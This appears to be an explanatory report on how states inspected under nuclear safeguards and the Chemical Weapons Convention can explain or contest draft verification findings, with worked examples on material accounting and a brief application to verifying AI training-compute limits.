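# The right of inspected states to answer draft verification findings

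## Who makes a verification finding and when the inspected state can answer

Many international agreements on dangerous technologies let inspectors check whether members comply. When inspectors find something that looks wrong, the government concerned can usually explain it before the report reaches the countries that will judge the matter, or at about the same time. This right of reply covers any entitlement to explain, supply evidence on, comment on or contest a finding. It exists in nuclear safeguards, through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons. It also exists under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

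In an invented case, inspectors visit a factory that makes reactor fuel. The ledger lists 212 canisters of uranium powder in the store, but the inspectors count 211. An official escorting them says that the missing canister went to the plant's laboratory two days ago and that a clerk forgot to record the move. That may well be true, but a government that had taken the canister for a weapons programme would say the same thing.

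The inspected state is the country that has to account for the canister. The inspectors belong to the secretariat, the treaty organisation's permanent staff, which establishes facts and drafts reports. These reports go to a governing body of member states, which decides what happens next. At the IAEA this is the 35-member Board of Governors, and at the OPCW it is the 41-member Executive Council.

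### Establishing a fact and judging a breach

It is a fact that one canister was not in the store, but whether the state broke its agreement is a judgement, and the laboratory story would not settle it even if true. In *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, lists violations of the agreed recording system among examples of non-compliance. A clerk who forgets to make an entry could therefore put a state in breach, though hardly a serious one.

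The Chemical Weapons Convention separates fact-finding from judgement fairly cleanly. The inspectors' final report may contain only facts relevant to compliance and an account of how well the state cooperated. After a challenge inspection, which takes place at short notice because another state suspects a breach, the Executive Council then considers "whether any non-compliance has occurred", in the words of the Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article. But once inspectors have established that a member used chemical weapons, the breach follows almost by definition. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes a finding on attacks in Syria in March 2017 as the secretariat's first formal charge that a member had used them. The Executive Council approved its decision on the matter by 29 votes to 3, with 9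 abstentions.

In nuclear safeguards, both the inspectors and the Board have some claim to judge compliance. Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute makes inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance". They report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board, and the Board then acts on any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls this procedure clear and automatic in theory, but practice has been looser. According to Carnegie Endowment (2011), the Board's rules of procedure leave the decision to report a matter largely to the Director General. Heinonen adds that the secretariat has sometimes avoided the word "non-compliance" and left it to the Board. Its 2003 reports on Iran described a "failure to meet its obligations", and the Board did not adopt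 the stronger term until September 2005. In the case of Iraq in 1991, the secretariat used the word first and the Board confirmed it.

Sources differ even on the number of past cases. Heinonen counts eight breaches that the Director General reported to the Board, while the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counts six cases of non-compliance. The difference is probably Egypt and South Korea. The Board expressed serious concern about both but saw no need to report them to the UN Security Council.

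The inspected state can therefore argue about two different things. It can tell the secretariat that the canister is in the laboratory, and tell the governing body that a clerk's slip is not a violation worth acting on.

### Five points at which a state can answer

The opportunities to answer fall at five points between the inspector's first question and the governing body's decision.

| Point of reply | Who has seen the finding | Who controls the text | What the state can still correct |
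|---|---|---|---|
| During the inspection | Inspectors, site staff and the state's escorts | Nobody; there are only notes | The observation itself, since inspectors can recount or look elsewhere |
| Closing meeting | The same people, and headquarters if a question remains open | The head of the inspection team | Misunderstandings and gaps, while the team is still in the country |
| Written draft | The secretariat, and any state that received a preliminary version | The secretariat | Wording, calculations and the handling of confidential details |
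| Comments attached to the final report | The secretariat, including its head | The secretariat for the report, the state for its comments | How readers understand the findings, but not the findings |
| Before the governing body | Member states, possibly including rivals | The governing body, for its own decision | The judgement and its consequences |

Not every procedure includes all five. In a routine chemical inspection, for instance, the team goes from the closing meeting to a finished report without showing the state a draft.

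The first point is most useful to a state with a true explanation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors must raise an ambiguity promptly, and the state's representative must clear it up during the inspection. If that fails, the inspectors notify headquarters at once and include the open question in their report, along with the state's clarification. At the fuel factory, somebody can still walk over to the laboratory at this point and read the number on the canister. A month later the laboratory may have used up the powder, and the state will have only paperwork to offer. According to Heinonen, nuclear inspectors also first give a state an opportunity to explain any inconsistency, whether the agency classes it as a discrepancy or as a more serious anomaly.

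A careful state also uses the inspection to collect evidence for later disputes. The chemical weapons rules entitle it to keep part of every sample or take duplicates, and to receive copies of the data that inspectors gather about its facilities. Without these, it would have little evidence to challenge a laboratory result that arrives after the inspectors have left.

The closing meeting must finish within 24 hours of the end of a chemical inspection. The team hands over its preliminary findings in writing, and its head signs them. The state's representative countersigns to show that he has taken note of the contents, which does not mean he agrees with them. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention says that at Indian plants its officials and the facility's staff review the preliminary report before the two sides sign. The nearest nuclear counterpart is the statement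 of results that the IAEA sends the state, usually within 60 days of each inspection. It lists any discrepancies and whether inspectors have resolved them. The agency treats the statement as preliminary because its evaluation may not be complete. Few people outside the agency and the state will know of any discrepancy by then, since the IAEA's model agreement bars staff from passing on inspection information, except to the Board and only as far as necessary.

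Once there is a written draft, the inspected state can dispute the text as well as what happens on site. The clearest example is in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* rules, under which the inspected state may propose changes to the draft final report. The secretariat must consider them and, "using its own discretion, wherever possible, adopt them". This wording favours adopting the state's changes but leaves the final decision to the secretariat. The Executive Council and the state that requested the inspection will normally already have a preliminary report, which they can compare with the final one.

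A state that comments on a final report has less influence over the findings but full control over what its comments say. In routine chemical inspections, the team has ten days to write what the OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) calls the "factual, final report". The state receives the report immediately, and any written comments it makes at once go into an annex. The report and annex must reach the OPCW's Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. If uncertainties remain, the Director-General asks the state for clarification. The Executive Council is told only if those uncertainties persist or the facts suggest a breach, so a convincing reply at this stage can end a case before other governments learn of it.

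By the time a case reaches the governing body, the physical evidence is seldom the main subject. After a challenge inspection, both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection may take part in the Executive Council's review, and each can submit its own assessment. Member states can also consider matters outside an inspector's job. In 1992 Romania's new government told the IAEA about secret reprocessing experiments carried out in 1985 under the previous regime, and asked for an inspection. Nobody disputed the facts, and the Director General called the experiments non-compliance, but the Board passed the case to the Security Council "for information purposes" only.

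### False alarms and missed violations

Verification can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a finding that suggests a breach where there was none. A missed violation is a real breach that inspectors fail to find or that somebody clears by mistake. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a probability for each. The false alarm probability, α, is the chance that the data indicate missing material when no diversion has occurred. The non-detection probability, β, is the chance that a test fails to detect a diversion that has occurred. The agency generally sets α at a small value, such as 1%, because its staff must investigate every alarm.

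Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed removals, and vice versa. Suppose that a plant's measurement errors are normally distributed with standard error σ, and that inspectors raise an alarm whenever the apparent loss of material exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 2.33σ, they raise a false alarm 1% of the time at a plant where nothing is missing. If a government has removed 3σ of material, they miss it about 25% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 1.64σ cuts the misses to about 9% but raises false alarms to 5%. Reducing both requires better evidence, such as more samples or more precise instruments.

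A state's reply can act like better evidence or like a higher threshold for a finding. In a hypothetical set of 100 mismatches, 90 are innocent and 10 are diversions, and the secretariat drops a case as soon as it hears a plausible story. If the state can produce such a story in 80 of the innocent cases and 5 of the guilty ones, false alarms fall from 90 to 10, and missed violations rise from none to 5. A secretariat that checked each story in the laboratory would still avoid most of those false alarms and would miss far fewer violations. The effect of a reply on accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors can still test it, which gets harder at each later point in the table.

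### Training runs and FLOP limits

The same problem would arise under an agreement to restrict AI development. A large AI model gets most of its abilities in a training run. During the run, thousands of specialised chips process a huge body of text or other data, and software gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. The result is a file of parameters, which its owner can copy.

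The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For ordinary language models, a rough estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Negotiators might set a limit in FLOP because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and because developers can estimate the figure before a run begins, when there is no model to test. Harack, Trager and colleagues also point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. But a FLOP limit measures the danger that worries negotiators only indirectly. Harack and colleagues plan for the possibility that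 better algorithms will soon get much more from the same computation, and that developers will be able to split a run across several small data centres.

Inspectors cannot count arithmetic operations directly, so they would have to reconstruct the total from other evidence. A chip register would list the hardware a site holds, data-centre logs would show which jobs ran and for how long, and electricity use would indicate whether the chips were busy. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty days. A thirty-day gap in the logs of such a site would therefore leave up to about 10²⁵ FLOP unaccounted for, and the operator would probably offer an explanation.

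Inspectors could not yet rely on such records. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Governments can see from outside how much their rivals invest in chips and power supply, but they cannot reliably tell what the chips are computing.

As of early December 2026, no AI agreement with an international inspectorate is in force. In April 2026, *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) still placed such a body in the long term and recommended that governments oversee AI laboratories bilaterally in the near term. The paper surveyed 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements and found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. An AI agreement between two countries that followed this pattern would have no independent secretariat to circulate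 a draft and no governing body to hear the inspected state afterwards, so that state would have to make its case to inspectors who work for the other country.

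## How nuclear inspectors raise discrepancies and anomalies with a state

Two model texts set out how the IAEA's secretariat and Board must treat an inspected state. The older is the model safeguards agreement of the early 1970s, which officials usually call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. States that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty sign an agreement based on it. Many have also signed an Additional Protocol, based on a model that the IAEA Board approved in 1997. The protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for undeclared activities. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints both models.

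An invented plant that processes plutonium will serve as the example here. At its yearly stocktaking, 7 kg of plutonium seems to be missing.

### What counts as a discrepancy or an anomaly

The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a discrepancy as an inconsistency within a plant's records, between those records and the state's reports to the agency, or between either of these and what inspectors observe or learn from seals and cameras. The missing canister at the fuel factory was a discrepancy. Inspectors resolve a discrepancy by tracing it to an innocent cause or obtaining another satisfactory explanation. If they cannot, the agency may determine that declared material is missing.

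An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion of nuclear material or misuse of safeguarded items. The term also covers any problem that prevents or hinders the agency from drawing a conclusion about the state. The glossary's examples include a refusal of access, evidence of tampering with the agency's equipment, unreported changes to a plant's design and a significant difference in inventory. The 7 kg in our example could therefore start as a discrepancy and become a possible anomaly once the agency has analysed it statistically.

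Some anomalies involve no wrongdoing. One example in the glossary is the agency's inability to meet a safeguards objective in a state, "regardless of the reason", which would presumably include a plant that inspectors cannot reach because of a war. Another is a question that remains open after follow-up, so a state that has done nothing wrong can create an anomaly by ignoring the agency's letter about a small question.

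The agency classifies each issue by how much it interferes with drawing a conclusion, not by how guilty the state looks. A state would gain little by disputing the glossary's definitions, because they have no legal status.

### Seven missing kilograms of plutonium

Whether a difference is suspicious depends largely on the form of the material. The books should balance exactly at a plant that handles countable items, such as sealed canisters or fuel assemblies, so any difference there points to a problem, even if it is only a clerk's mistake. A plant that handles powders and liquids will nearly always show some difference, because every measurement has some error.

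Accountants at such a plant calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF. They add receipts to the opening stock, subtract shipments, and compare the result with the closing stock that staff have actually measured:

MUF = (800 + 200 − 190) − 803 = 7 kg

The plant's records list 810 kg of plutonium, but its operators can find only 803 kg. The 7 kg difference is not trivial, because the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb.

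The agency then checks whether measurement error could explain the difference. It combines the errors in all four quantities into one standard deviation, σ, and traditionally treats a difference as statistically significant if it exceeds 2σ or 3σ, depending on how many false alarms the agency will accept. If nothing is missing and the errors are normally distributed, a difference beyond 2σ in either direction occurs in about one balance in 22, and a difference beyond 3σ in about one in 370.

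At a plant where σ is 2 kg, the 3σ limit is 6 kg, so an apparent loss of 7 kg of plutonium exceeds it. At a plant with poorer measurements, where σ is 3 kg, the limit rises to 9 kg and the same loss falls within it.

The state replies with records showing that 4 kg of powder was held up in pipes and filters and not included in the stocktaking. Counting it raises the closing stock to 807 kg and reduces the difference to 3 kg.

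| Measurement uncertainty (σ) | 2σ limit | 3σ limit | 7 kg missing, before the reply | 3 kg missing, after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 4 kg | 6 kg | Above both limits | Below both limits |
| 3 kg | 6 kg | 9 kg | Above the 2σ limit only | Below both limits |
| 4 kg | 8 kg | 12 kg | Below both limits | Below both limits |

The last row is probably the most realistic. Under the international standards listed in the IAEA glossary, a plutonium fabrication plant should be able to close its balance with an uncertainty of 0.5%, or about 4 kg on 810 kg. If somebody removed 8 kg from such a plant, a 3σ test would detect it only about one time in six. Inspectors therefore also measure a random sample of containers themselves, rather than relying on the operator's balance alone. This second check catches an operator who removes plutonium without changing the records, since the books would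 still balance but the container would be short.

The reply may help the state more than the table suggests, because an operator rarely knows exactly how much powder is stuck in a pipe. If the estimate of 4 kg has a standard deviation of 1.5 kg, and its error is independent of the others, a plant with a σ of 2 kg has a combined σ of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 kg. Its 3σ limit rises from 6 kg to 7.5 kg, so the reply reduces the apparent loss and also increases the loss that the agency would overlook.

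As with the missing canister, a guilty state could offer the same explanation as an innocent one. Discards, transfers to waste, corrections to the accounts and similar entries can bring the difference to any desired value if nobody verifies them, and the glossary calls them "MUF tuners". Here the inspectors could measure the radiation from the pipes, or ask the operator to clean them out and weigh the powder. They could not order the cleaning, because the model agreement does not let inspectors operate a plant or direct its staff.

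Even an unverified explanation commits the state to a claim about where the material is. The 4 kg is now recorded as stock inside the equipment, so it should turn up when the plant is next cleaned out. If only 1 kg does, the other 3 kg reappears as a new difference in that period's balance. The agency also adds up differences over several periods, and would see 3 kg from the first balance and 3 kg from the second. A false claim of hold-up may therefore only delay the question, though a delay might be enough for a state with a bomb programme.

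### Explaining the difference to the agency

Most of the discussion about the 7 kg would happen well before anyone drafted a report to the Board. Under the model agreement, the state must send its material balance report within 30 days of the stocktaking, and may correct it later. The agency can ask for "amplifications or clarifications" of any report as far as safeguards require, and the state must supply them, so explaining is a duty at this stage as well as an opportunity. If the state has reason to believe that it may have lost more than an agreed amount of material, it must also make a special report without delay, whether or not inspectors have noticed the loss.

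Paragraph 90 in turn requires the IAEA to tell the state the results of its inspections and the conclusions it has drawn. The IAEA reports the results in a statement, normally within 60 days of the inspection. A separate statement of conclusions gives the material unaccounted for, as verified by the IAEA, in each part of a plant that keeps its own material balance. The IAEA usually sends it within 60 days of the end of the month in which it verified the stock.

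If our plant took stock on 1 March and inspectors verified it on 10 March, the state's report would be due by 31 March. The statement of results would normally arrive by about 9 May and the statement of conclusions by about 30 May. The state would have several chances to mention the pipes before it received the agency's official figure, roughly three months after the stocktaking.

Paragraph 90 does not include a comment period. A state that disagrees with a statement can write back, and under paragraph 20 either side can insist on consultations about how to interpret or apply the agreement. But the agency does not have to hold its conclusions until the state replies, or attach the reply to anything it later sends the Board.

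Under paragraph 73, the agency can seek a special inspection if it considers the available information, "including explanations from the State", inadequate. A special inspection goes beyond the routine visits or the places they cover. The two sides must consult at once, and the agency obtains the extra access in agreement with the state.

A reluctant government could try to draw out these consultations, but the model agreement gives the agency some protection. Under the text reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, the agency gives notice of a special inspection as promptly as possible after consulting the state, and the notice of arrival normally forms part of the consultations. If the two sides still disagree about the need for access, the matter can go to the Board or to arbitration, unless it is urgent. Fisher and Mayhew (2023), in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration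 under Safeguards Agreements*, describe special inspections as deeply politicised and note that the agency has not invoked its right to one since 1993, when North Korea refused.

### Answering before the Board

Once the Director General reports the matter, the Board has two separate powers. Under paragraph 18, if it decides that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nobody has diverted material, it can call on the state to act without delay, even if the state has already started a formal dispute. Paragraph 18 does not mention a hearing. In our example, the Board might require the operator to let inspectors into the room with the pipes before anybody cleans them. This works as an interim measure, since the state can still argue its case but cannot make inspectors wait while evidence disappears.

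Under paragraph 19, it is enough for the Board to find that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board does not have to find that the state diverted anything. This leaves the state with the practical burden of removing the doubt, so a reply that says only that the agency has no proof of diversion is not sufficient.

To balance this, the Board must consider how much assurance the safeguards already applied have provided. It must also give the state "every reasonable opportunity to furnish the Board with any necessary reassurance". This is the closest the model agreement comes to a right to a hearing before judgement. But the state makes its case to the Board after the Director General has reported, and probably after other governments have formed a view. The paragraph sets no time limit, so the Board decides what is reasonable. It could give a state a week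 to produce existing records of the hold-up and several months to dismantle a production line.

Reassurance seems to work in some cases. Fisher and Mayhew mention states that had violated their agreements but whose cases never went to the UN Security Council. They cautiously attribute this to quick clarification of anomalies, good cooperation or little concern among Board members. These explanations are hard to separate, because a state that clears up a question quickly is also cooperating, and Board members who were never very worried will accept its answer more easily.

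A finding under paragraph 19 allows the Board to take the measures in Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute. The Board calls on the state to remedy the situation and reports the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state fails to act, the Board may suspend assistance, ask for the return of material and equipment, and suspend the state's privileges of membership. The Statute requires the Board to report to the UN after a finding of non-compliance, whereas under paragraph 19 the Board "may" do so. Neither the Statute nor the model agreement defines non-compliance, and the word does not appear in the model agreement. According to Fisher and Mayhew, the secretariat's draft of paragraph 19 referred to compliance, but the reference was removed after intensive consultations with member states.

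Because the term is undefined, the state can argue about what it covers. Fisher and Mayhew note that a literal reading of paragraph 19 would include states where fighting makes inspection unsafe, which nobody would call cheating. The Board therefore has to use judgement, and an inspected state can try to persuade it that an unexplained discrepancy of, say, 3 kg does not warrant a report to the United Nations.

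Paragraph 21 gives the state a place in that discussion. The state can ask the Board to consider any question about the interpretation or application of its agreement, and the Board must then invite it to take part. The governments that negotiated the model agreement regarded this right to take part as the paragraph's most important feature and adopted it without dissent. The right matters because the IAEA was applying safeguards in 185 states at the end of 2021, and most of them have no seat on the Board at any given time. Without paragraph 21, a state's rivals on the Board could discuss its plutonium while it was excluded. A state without a seat can take part in the discussion but still has no vote.

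### Why a state cannot take the finding to arbitration

Under paragraph 22 of the model agreement, either side can take other unresolved disputes to a tribunal of three arbitrators. The state and the agency each name one arbitrator, and those two choose a chairman. If a side fails to name its arbitrator within 30 days, or the two arbitrators cannot agree on a chairman within another 30, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. Decisions need the agreement of two arbitrators and bind both sides.

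Findings under paragraph 19 are an exception to arbitration, so a state cannot ask a tribunal to overturn the Board's finding that the agency is unable to rule out diversion, or to cancel the measures that follow from it. The negotiators debated whether to allow such challenges. In Fisher and Mayhew's account, the secretariat proposed excluding disputes over diversion, and member states agreed that arbitration should not detract from the agency's power to judge non-compliance. Another possible reason for the exclusion is that a government could start a case just to gain time, since forming the tribunal could take two months or more before it heard any evidence.

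The wording of paragraph 22 would still let a state seek arbitration over an earlier, narrower question, such as whether the agreement gave the agency the right to demand access to a particular room. The Board could demand urgent action under paragraph 18 even while the tribunal was sitting. Fisher and Mayhew instead give the example of a case the agency might bring against a state that had obstructed inspectors for a long time.

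Neither the agency nor any state has ever used the arbitration procedure. Fisher and Mayhew think both have reason to hesitate. Losing a case would damage the agency's credibility, and a win by one state might encourage others to bring weak claims. They would still keep arbitration as an option, but they expect diplomacy to come first. That prediction seems right, though it leaves a state's legal remedies in safeguards disputes almost entirely untested.

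### Questions under the Additional Protocol

Unlike the plutonium example, many questions under the Additional Protocol do not start with a number. Suppose a satellite image shows a new building with heavy ventilation beside a research centre, and the state has declared it as a warehouse. The agency has no measured loss to compare with 3σ, but it has a doubt about whether the declaration is correct and complete, and it may ask for access to resolve it.

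Article 4.d requires the agency to give the state an opportunity to clarify the question and help resolve it. The agency normally does this before requesting access, so the state could first send floor plans or explain that the building stores chemicals. It may request access immediately if it "considers that delay in access would prejudice the purpose" of the visit. In either case, the agency "shall not draw any conclusions" about the question until the state has had its opportunity.

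If the agency fears that somebody will empty the warehouse, it can inspect first, but it must still hear the state's explanation afterwards. The agency decides whether this exception applies, and the article does not require the state's consent. Notice is normally at least 24 hours. When inspectors combine the visit with other inspection work on the same site, notice can be as short as two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. The notice must be in writing and give the reasons for access, so even a state that received no earlier question will know roughly what it has to answer.

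This seems a better design than a fixed comment period before every visit, because the evidence most at risk from delay is also the evidence that would test the state's explanation. If a building really is a chemical store, a delay would not change that. The drawback is that an innocent state has to receive inspectors at short notice even when its officials could have settled the matter with one document.

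Article 4.d requires the agency to give the state an opportunity to reply. The agency does not have to receive a reply before drawing a conclusion, so a state cannot block one by staying silent. But the article does not say how long the opportunity must last, so a government could still complain that three days were too few to find twenty-year-old construction records.

A state can also reply by inviting the inspectors in. Under Article 8, it may offer access to places that the protocol does not otherwise cover, or ask the agency to carry out verification at a particular location. The agency must make every reasonable effort to act on such a request without delay. For an innocent state, this may be the most persuasive answer, since the inspectors can see the site for themselves. Article 7 lets the state arrange the visit to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others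 build weapons, as long as the arrangements do not prevent the agency from resolving its question.

Article 4.d applies only in connection with the wider access that the Additional Protocol provides. The 7 kg of plutonium missing at the plant falls under the safeguards agreement, which contains no similar ban on drawing conclusions before the state has had a chance to explain. Inspectors do ask for explanations in such cases, as the definition of a resolved discrepancy assumes. But the explicit legal protection covers the warehouse and not the missing plutonium, and a state that has signed no Additional Protocol does not have it.

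Article 10 then requires the agency to tell the state about its activities within 60 days of carrying them out. The agency must send the results on any question it had raised as soon as possible, and within 30 days of establishing them. It must provide its overall conclusions once a year.

The 30 days start only when the agency has established its results, so they do not include laboratory time. If inspectors took dust samples at the warehouse on 1 March, the state would have an account of the visit by 30 April. If the laboratory work and evaluation lasted until 1 July, the results could arrive as late as 31 July, five months after the visit. These deadlines all apply to the agency, and Article 10, like paragraph 90, sets no fixed period for the state to comment on the information it receives.

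### Why states wanted written limits

The discovery in 1991 that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement led the secretariat to review the whole system, and the protocol grew out of that review. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes the arguments that followed. Some proposed measures covered places and activities well beyond nuclear material accounting, and governments disagreed about whether existing agreements already allowed them.

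At the Board's meeting in March 1995, Spain favoured reading safeguards agreements in light of their purpose of preventing diversion, while Egypt preferred a restrictive interpretation. France, speaking for the European Union, said that measures beyond the existing agreements would need an explicit and voluntary commitment from each state. The secretariat observed that the agency could not interpret a safeguards agreement alone, because it has two parties, and that a state that merely gave permission could later withdraw it. It therefore wanted a further legal instrument with each state.

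In June 1996 the Board set up a committee to draft one. Members hoped for precise language that balanced states' concerns against the need for effective measures. The text went through six complete drafts, three by the secretariat and three by the committee's chairman. Some of the hardest issues were constitutional, including individual rights and inspectors' access to private property. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that the committee addressed whether states would have to pass new laws on private activities by asking them for "every reasonable effort".

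None of these speeches was about a right of reply, but they help explain why the protocol contains one. Governments were agreeing to let inspectors ask about buildings, research and manufacturing on the basis of a doubt. At a plutonium plant, statistics give some protection to a state that keeps honest books, because the agency has to show that a loss is larger than measurement error would explain. No such threshold exists for a suspicious warehouse, so the protocol protects the state by requiring the agency to hear from it before drawing conclusions. The exception for urgent access keeps this requirement from defeating the inspection.

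The model agreement contains a similar compromise. States won, with little argument, the right to take part in the Board's discussions, but they did not get an outside tribunal for findings on diversion.

### Whether the state can see the Director General's draft

Neither the Statute nor the two model texts gives an inspected state the right to see the Director General's report in draft, to read it before the governors do, or to propose changes to its wording. They do entitle the state to the statements of results and conclusions under paragraph 90 and Article 10. The state is also entitled to consultations, to take part in the Board's discussion of questions the state raises, and to have a reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

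A Director General could still choose to show a draft to the state's officials, perhaps to check a date or remove a commercial secret. Fisher and Mayhew note that past Directors General have relied on consultations, back channels and closed sessions, any of which would give them a chance to share a draft. But this would be a courtesy, so a state that did not receive a draft could not cite a clause entitling it to one, and a later Director General could end the practice without breaking any agreement.

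For the government with the missing plutonium, the main difference is the wording. It will already know the 7 kg figure from the statement of conclusions and will have had time to dispute it. But it has no right to know in advance whether the Director General will describe its records of the hold-up as "under evaluation" or "not credible". If it objects, it may have to do so in front of governors who have already read the description.

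## How states comment on chemical weapons inspection reports, and what observers may do

Unlike the two nuclear model texts, the Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly gives an inspected state the right to comment on the inspectors' report. The state can only attach comments after a routine inspection of a declared site, but it can propose changes to the draft after a challenge inspection.

Most of the rules are in the Convention's Verification Annex. Part II of the annex covers inspections in general and Part X covers challenge inspections. Where the two differ, Part X prevails.

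Suppose a factory makes printing ink from thiodiglycol, a chemical that can also be turned into mustard gas. Its government has declared that the factory used 40 tonnes last year. Inspectors on a routine visit find delivery notes for 42 tonnes, but the stock has not grown. The manager says that 2 tonnes spoiled and a waste contractor burned them.

### Answering during a routine inspection

Officials of the inspected state may watch everything the inspectors do. They and the factory's staff also do much of the physical work, because inspectors may not operate the plant. Normally the staff take the samples while the inspectors watch, and they take any photographs the inspectors want. Each side keeps a copy of every photograph. By the end of the visit both sides should have nearly the same evidence, so they are less likely to disagree later about what was at the site.

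Inspectors may interview anyone who works at the factory, but only with an official from the inspected state present. The official can object that a question is irrelevant. If the head of the team insists that it is relevant, the state receives the question in writing. The team may record any refusal to answer, and the reason given, in the section of its report on cooperation. The official's presence could prevent misunderstandings, but could also keep a worker from mentioning something the government wants to hide.

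Inspectors should have samples analysed on site where possible, and the inspected state's officials have a right to be present. If the team sends samples away, at least two laboratories approved by the OPCW must analyse them, and the final report must describe the laboratories' equipment and methods. The state has no right to observe the analysis there, so it depends on its own chemists repeating the test on the duplicate samples to check the results.

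The official has to explain the missing 2 tonnes before the inspectors leave, and a receipt from the waste contractor might be enough. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention lists clearing up such doubts and protecting the factory's confidential information among the duties of the officers who escort inspectors. These duties can conflict because the file that proves what happened to the chemical may also contain prices or a recipe.

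### From preliminary findings to the Director-General

At the closing meeting, the inspected state's official countersigns the preliminary findings but does not have to accept them. The findings come with a list of the samples and document copies that the inspection team is taking away. This list shows the state what evidence the secretariat may rely on later.

The inspection report is confidential. An inspector who disagrees with colleagues may attach a separate observation, so the head of the organisation can receive a second opinion from an inspector as well as from the state's comments.

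If the inspection ended on 1 June, the report would be due by 11 June and would have to reach the Director-General, with the state's comments, by 1 July. The state may not have the full twenty or so days in between to comment, because the annex covers only comments that it makes "immediately", and nobody has defined that word in days. If the state's chemists needed three weeks to test the duplicate sample, the report could be sent before they finished. The state's safest course would be to comment at once that a test is under way and send the result later.

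If inspectors report that a factory failed to account for 2 tonnes of a chemical, the government can dispute the finding and attach a contractor's receipt as evidence, but the finding remains in the report. The Director-General then reads the report together with the government's response.

Paragraph 64 of Part II requires the Director-General to seek clarification if there are any uncertainties or if the state's cooperation fell short. At the ink factory, the Director-General might ask for the contractor's own records. Part II sets no deadline for this exchange, but if it fails, paragraph 65 requires a report to the Executive Council without delay.

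The Director-General can go to the Council without asking the state for further explanation if the established facts suggest a breach, the report is clear and the state cooperated properly. A state facing strong evidence may therefore have fewer chances to reply than one facing an ambiguous delivery note. It can still reply during the visit, at the closing meeting and in its comments attached to the report.

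### Ten days to answer another government

Other governments can also raise doubts about a state. Article IX, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces in full, encourages but does not require members to try to resolve such doubts among themselves before anyone requests a challenge inspection. A state that receives a direct question must answer within ten days and explain how its information resolves the matter.

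The questioner can instead go through the Executive Council. The Council forwards the request within 24 hours, the state being questioned replies within ten days of receiving it, and the Council passes on the reply within another 24 hours. If the questioner finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for more, and the Council may have the Director-General set up a group of experts to examine the evidence and report the facts. If still dissatisfied, the questioner can request a special session of the Council.

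According to OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom asked the Council on 5 March 2026 to obtain clarification from Russia, and the request went to Moscow the same day. The five had accused Russia of using chemical weapons. In February, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tougher measures against Russia, had urged members to seek an OPCW investigation that would include the death of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny.

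Russia replied on 13 March, within the ten days. That was the last day of the Council's session, so members had little time to consider the answer together, and they kept the matter on their agenda. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) records that France wrote to the Council again on 4 May. This was exactly 60 days after the original request. Article IX allows the requesting state to seek a special session of all the Convention's members if its doubt remains unresolved after 60 days, though the date of the French letter may be a coincidence. In July, RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026) reported that the Russian envoy had denied accusations that his country was unwilling to cooperate and insisted that it gives all its explanations on time.

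That defence may be correct about the timing. Punctuality is easy to check, but the two sides usually disagree about whether an answer is sufficient. A similar request about Sudan, from Mauritania, Chad and Benin, also produced a reply without ending the matter. The Council noted Sudan's clarifications in July 2025 and kept the issue open that October. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* still called on Sudan to release the findings of its own investigation.

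A government under suspicion can use the same procedure against its accusers. After Navalny's poisoning in 2020, governments put questions to Russia under Article IX with the usual ten-day limit, HSToday reported. Russia used the same paragraph of Article IX to demand that Germany, where doctors had treated Navalny, hand over its test results and biological samples within ten days, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*. Such a demand could be a real attempt to check the evidence, since a state can hardly contest a laboratory result it has never seen. It could also be a way to make the accuser spend time answering questions.

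### How a challenge inspection runs

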